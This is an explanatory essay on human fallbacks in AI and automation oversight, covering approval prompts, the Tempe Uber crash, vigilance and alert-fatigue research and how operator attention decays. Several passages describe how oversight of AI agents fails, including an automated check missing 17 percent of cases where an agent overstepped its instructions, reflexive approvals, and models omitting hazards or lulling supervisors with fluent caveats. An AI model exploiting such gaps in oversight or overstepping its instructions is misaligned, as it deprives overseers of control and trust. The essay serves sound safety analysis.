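# Human fallbacks in AI oversight and the decay of operator vigilance

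## What an AI system relies on when it hands a decision to a person

A human fallback is a design that relies on a person to catch or resolve what an automated system cannot. Pilots, train drivers and control-room operators have filled that role for decades, and many AI products now depend on it too. Escalation is the step in which the software meets something doubtful or dangerous and passes the decision, or a warning, to a person instead of acting alone. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, with overseers expected to watch for anomalies, avoid relying too heavily on the system, and override it when necessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do all this for each decision.

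### Four arrangements

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse a proposed action before it runs. The system waits for the answer, so time is rarely the difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, long used such prompts by default before running commands or changing files. An automated check has since taken over most of these approvals on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Manual approval returns if the check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

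An alarm signals a condition while the machine keeps running. A refinery operator who hears one has to find out what is wrong as the process continues to change.

A takeover request is a signal that a person must take control of a running system. A familiar example is a car that drives itself on a motorway and then returns control to the driver. The driver may have been reading, as permitted, and now has seconds to work out where the other cars are.

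In silent monitoring, the system gives no signal when it has a fault, so the person must notice the fault unaided. The other three arrangements become silent monitoring whenever the prompt, alarm or request fails to appear.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a handoff to a human operator can fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the Uber test car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its label for her (vehicle, bicycle, unknown object), and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, without alerting the operator,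 because the developers feared false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The operator, who was streaming a video on a phone, had looked down for five of the last six seconds.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. About nineteen minutes earlier on the same trip, the car had signaled that its automation was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. One pair of events proves little, but the operator who failed to monitor the car without an alert had handled a takeover request without trouble.

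### The chain, and what happens when you multiply it

For an escalation to prevent harm, the system must recognise trouble and its signal must arrive. A person must be present, notice the signal, understand it, decide correctly and act in time. Any of these steps can fail. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes how an indicator at Three Mile Island showed operators that a critical valve was closed when it had stuck open. The correct decision can also be to disregard an alarm, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that warnings of an American nuclear attack were false.

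Nuclear engineers have a formal way of handling the human part of this chain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets it out in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The method divides a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution and coordination between teams. An analyst then estimates two probabilities. P<sub>c</sub> is the chance that one of those functions fails even though there is enough time. P<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the time needed exceeds the time available. The NRC combines them as

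P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

where P is the chance that the action fails. Keeping time separate is useful, because attention cannot make up for its absence. With 0.2 seconds between alert and impact, P<sub>t</sub> in Tempe was practically 1. Even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for someone who needed three.

When an AI system hands a decision to a person, the outcome depends first on the machine's steps and then on the person's. As a hypothetical example, suppose the system recognises 80 percent of dangerous situations, and the signal reaches someone who is present in 95 percent of those. That person notices and understands the signal 90 percent of the time, and then decides correctly and acts in time in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Only about 62 percent of the dangers are then handled correctly (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), although no single step looks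 bad. A perfect person would raise that figure only to 76 percent, because no request reaches anyone in the other 24 percent of cases.

When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17 percent of them. In use, such an action would run without the system asking anyone. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how a model with a narrow assigned task may also leave out a hazard that it would otherwise report, and how a person who trusts the model is poorly placed to notice the omission.

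The product is correct only if each figure is the chance that a link holds when the earlier ones have held. In practice, analysts take each number from wherever they can find data and treat the links as independent, which tends to make the result too high. The 90 percent for noticing and understanding may come from drills and routine alarms, whereas a real emergency brings unfamiliar readings and several signals at once. If both human links fell to 0.6 in emergencies (again an invented figure), the chain would hold 27 percent of the time. Raising the first figure may also lower the third, because a system that recognises more trouble and handles it alone gives the person less to do.

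If tiredness spoils noticing and understanding on the same nights, the failures overlap, and the chain does no worse than the product of the two success rates suggests. Shared causes do damage where one check is supposed to back up another. Two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of dangers would together miss 1 percent if their misses were independent. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) explains that nuclear analysts do not assume independence because whatever made the first action fail, such as an unfamiliar situation or a wrong idea of what is going on, will probably affect the second. For a close link in thinking between two actions on the same system, the paper's screening method adds a failure probability of 0.3 to the second. Once the first reviewer has missed a danger, the second reviewer's chance of missing it then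 rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and the pair miss 3.7 percent of dangers.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Two links in the chain, the system's recognition of trouble and the person's judgement, are problems of telling danger from normality. Signal detection theory supplies the vocabulary for both. Suppose that a reviewer sees 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous (the numbers are invented):

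| | Reviewer says "danger" | Reviewer says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous cases | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| 9,900 safe cases | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections |

The base rate is the share of cases that are dangerous. If it is 1 percent, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of dangerous cases and wrongly stops 5 percent of safe ones will give 585 warnings in 10,000 cases, and only 90 of those, about 15 percent, will be correct. If the base rate is 0.1 percent, fewer than 2 percent of the same reviewer's warnings will be correct.

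Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell danger from normality. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before saying "danger". The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is about 2.9. If d′ stays the same, changing the criterion reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A stricter criterion could cut the false alarms from 495 to 99, but the reviewer would then catch 73 dangers instead of 90.

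Anthropic's automated check is a real example. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones. With a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, those figures became 0.4 percent and 17 percent. On the formula above, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second look discriminated better and also demanded more evidence. (With only 52 dangerous cases behind the miss rates, this is a rough reading.)

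The same distinction matters for people, because a watcher who reports fewer dangers late in the day may be seeing less, or may have become less willing to say "danger" after hours without any. A raw approval rate also cannot show whether people are paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. But if 99 percent of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 percent of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject some for being clumsy rather than dangerous. Telling attention from reflex requires a test with dangers known in advance. When Anthropic ran such a test, most people let the danger pass.

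### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants, is the classic account of why the human links weaken. In its account, designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

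Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may make the process oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it. Their knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall, because people remember best what they use often. They also need to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must act at once has no time to do this. Since a takeover usually means that something is wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation leaves them with less skill and a heavier workload.

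Bainbridge also held, citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, which raises the question of "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". Nor can the person check the computer's decisions in real time if the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more variables. Good automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for its effects until they are beyond control.

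Bainbridge stated the half-hour limit too absolutely, since the experiments measured a fall in detection, not its disappearance. Most of the rest of the argument is reasoning from a handful of studies, but it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, whose plans, reasoning and tool calls accumulate faster than a supervisor can read them. They report that experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, though theirs is a position paper and some of its evidence on agents is self-reported. Hallsworth adds a problem that control-room operators did not face in 1983. A language model can produce fluent caveats about its own output, which can make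 a human supervisor less vigilant by suggesting that the model is checking its own work, although it is often a poor judge of its own errors.

### Three speeds of decay

These losses happen at different speeds. Within a single shift, a person who keeps watching for rare signals detects fewer of them or responds more slowly, which is called the vigilance decrement. Laboratory experiments measure this loss best.

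Over weeks, operators develop habituation and automation complacency, which have nearly opposite causes. Habituation is a weakening response to many signals that arrive without consequence. Complacency develops when a system fails so rarely that the operator checks it less. The NTSB cited earlier research finding that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, and concluded that operators are more likely to become complacent as a system improves. It blamed complacency for the Tempe operator's distraction. Sleep would not have cured that complacency, and fatigue from monitoring is a poor explanation for the distraction because the video had been playing for the whole trip.

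People who check less are not always less vigilant, however. A summary of Anthropic's usage data, reposted by the investment body CFA UK, shows that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. At least some of them seem to have switched from approving actions to monitoring the agent, which is a different task with its own weaknesses.

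Operators lose skill over months or years. Hallsworth cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot cut out and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Bainbridge saw that skill is also lost between generations, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators who rely on skills their successors will never acquire. A fallback can therefore look sound in its early years because its operators have training that the new system no longer provides.

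### Too many requests, and too few

Asking people to check more often does not cure inattention when real problems are rare, because nearly all the extra requests are false alarms. The person learns to expect that approval is the right answer, and has less time for each request. Hallsworth calls the strain of checking a large volume of machine output the "verification burden", and cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12 percent more mental fatigue.

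Cutting requests to almost none causes the other condition, which Hallsworth calls "vigilance atrophy." The person stops expecting anything and gets no practice. The same employee can suffer from both conditions on the same day, and the remedies conflict. Bainbridge had already noted that a mass of flashing red lights confuses an operator, but that an operator who deals with frequent alarms at least gains experience in thinking about the process and controlling it. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

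## Estimating how much a watching person misses

Bainbridge's half-hour limit goes back to a wartime problem. British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of the blips on their radar screens as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. The chapter and most later reviews trace vigilance research to the experiment he built.

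### The clock test

Mackworth's participants watched a 6-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as twelve jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. At either rate, no more than 1 percent of the pointer's moves were jumps.

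During a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. In another version, participants also had to wait for a telephone message. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but detections rose sharply after the message came at the one-hour mark and urged them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, because a different kind of prompt had no effect. Mackworth had told some participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone and that they should then expect more signals.

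Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals. When the eyes did not have to follow a moving signal, detection declined quickly but only slightly, and the decline was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger declines, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

A designer needs to know how much a watching person misses at the start, as well as how much detection declines over time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. One group detected nearly 85 percent of the signals at the start and about 75 percent at the end. The other two fell from roughly 70 percent to just above 50, so they were missing about three signals in ten before time on watch had reduced their detection at all.

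### Lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion, or a lapse

Two studies from 1963 gave different explanations for why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that observers became less sensitive to signals. The tasks differed in pace, among other things, and Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments suggested that pace affected which of these changes occurred.

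Parasuraman's participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, every sound was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone inside it, so each sound held all the information needed to judge it. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if people were growing more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

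In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread. The average drop between the first and last parts of a watch was 0.73 on a standardised scale, and the median was 0.55. Pace still mattered, but its effect depended on the type of judgement. For successive judgements about physical properties such as loudness, the predicted drop grew from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous judgements about digits or letters, it grew to about 0.5. It shrank slightly as the pace rose for simultaneous judgements about physical properties and successive judgements about digits or letters.

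Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many of these losses could be artefacts, because people give almost no false alarms in short, easy tasks. Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 90 to 80 percent only because their criterion has become stricter. If the false-alarm rate began at 0.2 percent, it should fall to about 0.05 percent. But in 200 harmless events the experimenter would expect 0.4 false alarms at first and 0.1 later, and would probably count zero both times. The calculated sensitivity, d′, would then drop by 0.44 because it would include the lost hits but not the matching fall in false alarms, even though the watcher's actual sensitivity had not changed.

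To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures, naming animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared targets only with lures, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer declined. Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the critique had serious theoretical and methodological problems. *The vigilance decrement* partly agrees with them. It accepts that the artefact is real but does not accept the claim that sensitivity never declines.

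A third possibility is that the person has stopped attending altogether for a while. McCarley and Yamani (2021) measured detection of weak and strong signals early and late in a watch, and found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a large existing data set, they found evidence for lapses rather than for lost sensitivity. Reaction times also suggest lapses. In a simulated air traffic control task with a crowded screen and few signals, the average time to notice a signal rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. The quickest responses did not slow down, and most of the increase came from the slowest responses getting slower.

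This matters for a fallback because the three faults respond to different changes. A clearer display helps someone who can barely tell a dangerous situation from a normal one, but it does much less for someone who is looking out of the window, unless it also attracts attention. An average response time makes an operator look more reliable than they are if they usually respond at once but are sometimes absent for half a minute.

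A stricter criterion may not be a fault in the watcher at all. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion:

β = [P(normal) / P(danger)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here β is how many times more likely the evidence must be in a dangerous case than in a normal one before the person should say "danger". If 1 percent of cases are dangerous and both kinds of error matter equally, β is 99. It falls to 1 only if catching a danger matters 99 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, or 999 times as much if one case in a thousand is dangerous. A watcher who is told that misses are catastrophic, but who deals every day with false alarms and annoyed colleagues, is likely to settle on a much higher β than the organisation wants.

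Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies fits this account. People tended at first to report more signals than there were, then reported fewer until their reports roughly matched the actual number. Training can cause the initial error, because instructors show trainees many signals in a short time and the trainees then expect the same rate at work. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which a cautious watcher misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes even more cautious.

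### Worn out, bored or somewhere else

Joel Warm and colleagues argue that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Warm, Dember and Hancock, quoted by Gawron, call the idea that vigilance tasks demand too little "a myth". People who have just done such a task rate its workload near the top of NASA's standard scale, mainly because of mental demand and frustration. In one study, self-reported fatigue rose by 120 percent over a 40-minute watch.

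The opposing view is that the decrement occurs because too little happens to keep a person alert. Nicotine, caffeine, loud sound and the threat of an electric shock all reduce the decrement, as would be expected if falling arousal caused it. Others blame mind-wandering, the drift of attention to the person's own thoughts. The resource-control account is a compromise between these positions, in which the supply of attention stays the same but the person gradually loses control over where it goes.

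These theories conflict on whether a designer should make the job busier, and the experiments do not settle it. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays instead of one, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decrement returned. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation is enough and that several causes usually operate together. Because the results are so mixed, it would be unwise to add work to a monitoring job to keep someone alert without testing it on that job.

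### When the automation does most of the watching

Mackworth's participants looked for signals themselves, whereas someone who supervises automation usually watches for signals that the automation misses, while also doing other tasks.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested that situation in a simple flight simulation. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges, and they had to step in when the routine missed a malfunction. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People caught about 82 percent of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when it was constant. The difference appeared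 after about 20 minutes.

When the gauges were their only task, people caught nearly everything, whichever kind of automation they had. So the ones who missed two-thirds of the failures could see them perfectly well. Their complacency consisted in moving their attention to the work that seemed to need it, which is a reasonable thing to do with a steady machine. (The benefit of variation is one root of adaptive automation, which hands tasks back to the operator from time to time.)

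Even the constant routine in that experiment failed often enough to give people practice. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied the harder case of a single failure per session. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early, and people did worse when they had other tasks besides monitoring. Because each person had only one failure to catch, the study measured the share of people who caught it, not any individual's detection rate. That share is still closer to what the owner of a very reliable system needs to know, since the first serious failure may be the only one an operator ever meets.

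A later experiment extended the watch to two hours and gave 131 students a simulated fleet of four drones. Automation recommended answers for two surveillance tasks, and the students confirmed or changed them. One task was to count green diamonds on a map. The other was to check whether the automation had marked enemy tanks rather than friendly ones, which differed only slightly in shape. The recommendations were right 87 percent of the time for one group of students and 60 percent for the other.

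Accuracy on the diamonds fluctuated but was back near its starting level by the end. On the tanks, accuracy in the group with poor automation held steady for about 45 minutes, kept falling for the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see on the map that the drones were nearly home. With better automation, the decline was shorter. Both groups also left more items untouched after 45 minutes. In laboratory studies, most of the decline typically occurs within half an hour, so the later start here suggests that varied work can postpone it. Students rated the workload well below the middle of the scale, but their engagement fell steeply.

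On the tank task, tired students relied less on the automation, even when it was usually right, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. One explanation is that checking a recommendation is an extra task, and tired people drop tasks. Supervision over a long session can therefore fail in ways other than complacency. The experiment is a poor guide to rare failures, though, because even the better automation was wrong on about one in every seven or eight items.

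### Rare dangers cause misses from the start

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people can miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. Their participants searched cluttered images for a target, much as an airport screener searches X-rays of bags. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when about 1 percent did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. If ten bags in a thousand held weapons, a screener with the 30 percent miss rate would miss three of them on average, compared with fewer than one at the 7 percent rate.

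People miss these targets because the targets are rare, not because it is late in the shift. People who seldom find anything end each search sooner and need more evidence before they report a target. A rest break should restore a tired screener, but one who returns to the same stream of harmless bags still has the same reason to expect nothing.

The distinction helps show what a particular form of escalation fixes. An approval prompt tells a person exactly when to look, which removes much of what makes Mackworth's clock hard, but the low-prevalence effect remains if nearly every prompt is harmless. Whether approval decisions also get worse across a session is a separate question. The low-prevalence effect also makes a common kind of acceptance test misleading. A team that shows reviewers 50 good cases and 50 bad ones measures how they perform when danger is common, and on Wolfe's figures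 the miss rate in real use could be four times as high.

### Does any of this happen at work?

Robert Mackie argued in 1987 that laboratory findings about vigilance do not carry over straightforwardly to real operations. His objection deserves to be taken seriously because laboratory participants are usually new to the task and watch one dull display for a signal that has no consequences, while working operators often take breaks or do other tasks in between. In a 2000 study of nuclear control rooms, Mumaw and colleagues reported that experienced operators use their knowledge of the plant and its procedures to make up for some of what they would miss by watching passively. Adams's displays, which had many signal sources and produced no vigilance decrement, resemble a control room more than the clock does.

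Teichner, who worked in the field, was scathing about its experiments. Most gave participants very little practice, although the two studies that examined practice found that it considerably reduced misses. Few measured how well people could detect the signal when fresh, so nobody could tell how much their performance had declined. These faults bias the results in different directions. Lack of practice probably makes people miss more in the laboratory than they would at work, but many experimenters also averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

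Practice can even eliminate the decrement. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then stayed level throughout the watch. This is encouraging for an inspector who sees the same defect every day, but less so for someone waiting for a failure that has never happened before, because nobody can get that much practice at recognising it.

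In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) accept Mackie and Mumaw's point that experience, feedback and task structure change the size of the decline, but argue that the limits on attention are real and that designers keep ignoring them. Their main support is a 2026 scoping review of occupational research by Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, which found that performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Lifeguards' performance declined from as early as five minutes, and experience and a less crowded pool changed the size of the decline but did not remove it.

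Sharpe and colleagues overinterpret the effect sizes in their review. Many exceeded 0.70 in partial eta squared, which they read as showing that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. But partial eta squared leaves out variation due to other factors in the analysis, and in experiments that test the same people repeatedly, it normally leaves out stable differences between them too. A value of 0.70 can mean that nearly everyone declined by a similar small amount, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many dangers people missed.

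Some of the other field evidence could have causes besides declining vigilance. Radiologists take longer and diagnose less accurately after overnight shifts, and sailors who sleep badly have more lapses, but loss of sleep could explain both. Accidents are twice as severe in jobs that demand high vigilance, but those jobs may just be more dangerous. An experiment with US soldiers provides clearer evidence, though only from a simulation. The soldiers stood sentry duty for three hours, watching a realistic scene for pop-up silhouettes, and became slower to detect them. The experimenters recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

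On balance, the objection casts doubt on the estimated size of the decrement but not on its existence. Wartime radar operators were missing submarines before anyone built a clock test, so the decrement also occurs outside the laboratory. But very little data from ordinary work shows how large it is, and Sharpe and colleagues concede that a hard biological ceiling on attention remains unproven. They also expect the problem to grow where AI does the detecting and the person only handles exceptions. That is a plausible extension of the 1993 experiment, but they cite almost no direct measurements of it.

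### What a designer can carry over

Laboratory results are a much better guide to the direction of an effect in a new job than to its size. Most of the effects below come from *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

| Feature of the task | Effect on the watcher |
|---|---|
| Faint or brief signals | More misses. Leaving a signal visible for longer helps, up to about four seconds. |
| Signals at unpredictable times or places | Slower and less accurate detection. People neglect the places where signals seldom appear. |
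| Many harmless events | Usually a steeper decline, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. |
| Harmless events at irregular intervals | Worse detection, because the watcher cannot rest between them. |
| Comparison with a remembered standard | More vulnerable to a fast pace and to uncertainty about where to look. |
| Lost sleep | Detections in a simulated radar task fell from 100 to 70 percent as time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours. |

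Some of these are easy to change. If a screen shows the normal reading beside the current one, the operator doesn't have to remember it. If a warning stays up until someone acknowledges it, an operator whose attention has lapsed has a second chance to notice it.

Krulewitz and colleagues (1975) found that people who were switched abruptly from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate all along. Emergencies tend to speed events up in the same way, so a detection rate measured in quiet periods will overestimate how much a person catches in an emergency. Designers also can't count on a second watcher to catch what the first misses. Some experiments found that teams detected more than individuals, others found no benefit, and in at least one the team did worse.

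Suppose a designer has tested operators briefly, found that they catch 95 percent of dangers, and wants a figure for a long shift. Subtracting Mackworth's 10 percent would give about 85 percent, but that loss was measured in people who had one task, a signal they knew in advance, and a dozen chances to see it every half-hour. In the 1993 experiment, people went from nearly always catching one kind of failure to catching it a third of the time when they had other work and steady automation. The brief test may also have presented dangers far more often than the job does. At this stage, the estimate should be a wide range, with its lower end taken from the study whose base rate, competing tasks and signals are most like those of the job. Narrowing the range requires measurements on the job, usually made by planting faults.

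## Estimating what changes over weeks and months

A detection rate measured in an operator's first week also goes out of date. By the sixth month the operator may have dismissed hundreds of harmless signals, or watched a machine get nearly everything right, and may not have done the underlying task by hand since training. Very few studies follow anyone for that long. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven earlier studies of how people get used to computer security warnings, none of which followed its participants over time.

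The evidence below comes from two studies of repeated alerts, two workplaces where inattention was discovered, and one comparison of doctors before and after they started using AI. None of it measures how well the same people catch rare failures over months of reliable automation, which is what the person responsible for a human fallback most needs to know.

### Alerts that keep coming

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. Alerts in electronic records invited them to refer suitable patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7 percent per period, which was two weeks according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The same article reports that the rate started at about 50 percent and was still 35 percent in week 36. The rate fell more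 among community doctors than among university-based doctors.

The 2.7 percent must be a proportion of the current response rate, because losing 2.7 percentage points every two weeks would have left a rate of about 4 percent. A steady proportional loss would have left about 31 percent, so the decline probably slowed towards the end.

Referrals fell much faster, from about 33 percent to 9 percent, or roughly 7 percent per fortnight. If every referral counted as a response, the share of responses that led to a referral fell from two-thirds to a quarter. A hospital that monitored only responses would have seen a drop of less than a third and missed that referrals, the action the alerts were meant to produce, had fallen by nearly three-quarters.

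It's hard to say why. Doctors may have dismissed the alerts out of habit, or they may have learned which patients were unlikely to join the trial. Neither rate shows whether an ignored alert deserved a response. Clinicians' responses to some newly introduced reminders, however, have held steady, and *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research found no consistent relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians accept.

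Vance and colleagues measured how people's attention to repeated computer warnings declines and recovers. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 40 warnings, each four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied in colour, symbol or movement. On the first day, participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning. By the fifth day the average had fallen 19 percent to 7.35, with more than half of the drop occurring between the first day and the second.

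Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a session, participants' eyes made about 0.25 fewer stops each time a warning reappeared, or about 0.76 fewer by the fourth showing. The next day they regained 0.37, roughly half of the loss. The eye data suggested that this recovery shrank over the week, but the brain scans showed no clear trend. These figures are rough because there were only 15 participants, and someone who looks at fewer points on a warning may still obey it.

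The second experiment measured obedience. For three weeks, 102 students chose and installed three apps on their own phones each weekday, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each download listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos. They tested the students on these four permissions and said that students could lose their course credit for too many violations. Each student saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third contained a forbidden permission.

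At the start, students rejected 87 percent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76 percent. In the study's statistical model, the odds of rejecting a forbidden app fell by about 2.7 percent with each unchanging warning, or about 12 percent a day. After a break of a day or more, the odds roughly doubled, which would lift someone from 55 percent to about 73 percent. That estimate is uncertain because its margin of error just includes no recovery. The overall decline continued through two weekends despite any recovery during breaks.

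These studies don't give a standard weekly rate of decay. The students with unchanging warnings lost 37 percent of their initial rate in three weeks, while the doctors lost 30 percent of theirs in 36 weeks. The number of exposures is probably a better guide than the calendar, but counting only the system's own signals will underestimate it. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and one in a scanner, found that people used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them. Vance and colleagues cite a survey of 40,191 Android users who received an average of nearly 26 notifications a day. An escalation that looks like a chat message may therefore get a weak response the first time it appears.

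The doctors' responses and the eye movements both fell fastest early on. An acceptance test in the first few days will therefore tend to measure people near their best, and a second test a month later is more useful than a larger first test.

### Inattention that lasted for months

The operator in the Tempe crash had worked for Uber's test programme since June 2017 and had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. According to the NTSB, the company expected her to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

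When the operator started, each car carried two people, and the second did the recording. Uber merged the two jobs about five months before the crash. It reasoned that the new tablet made recording simple enough for one person, and the change let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the sole operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. A second person might have spotted the pedestrian and would have reminded the operator of her duties.

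The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, a single glance lasted 26.5 seconds. If a danger arises at a random moment, someone who looks down a third of the time has about a one-in-three chance of missing its start. Short glances may still leave time to react, so an estimate needs the length of the glances as well as the total time spent looking down.

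The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to complacency and found that Uber had neither adequately recognised that risk nor developed effective measures against it. The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from experiments with other people. The NTSB describes her behaviour on only one trip, which can't show whether she began the job attentively and got worse over 73 runs or used her phone from the start.

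Uber could have found out, because its cars had cameras facing the operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, but it kept no record of the checks that found nothing, so nobody can calculate how common violations were. The operator herself had no reprimands and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

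At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, inattention spread through much of the control-room staff. On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a report that operators had been sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered the plant's only running reactor to shut down within 36 hours (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* adds that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended, read material unrelated to their work and played video games. Murley (1988), who directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, testified that the agency had received information describing this conduct as pervasive.

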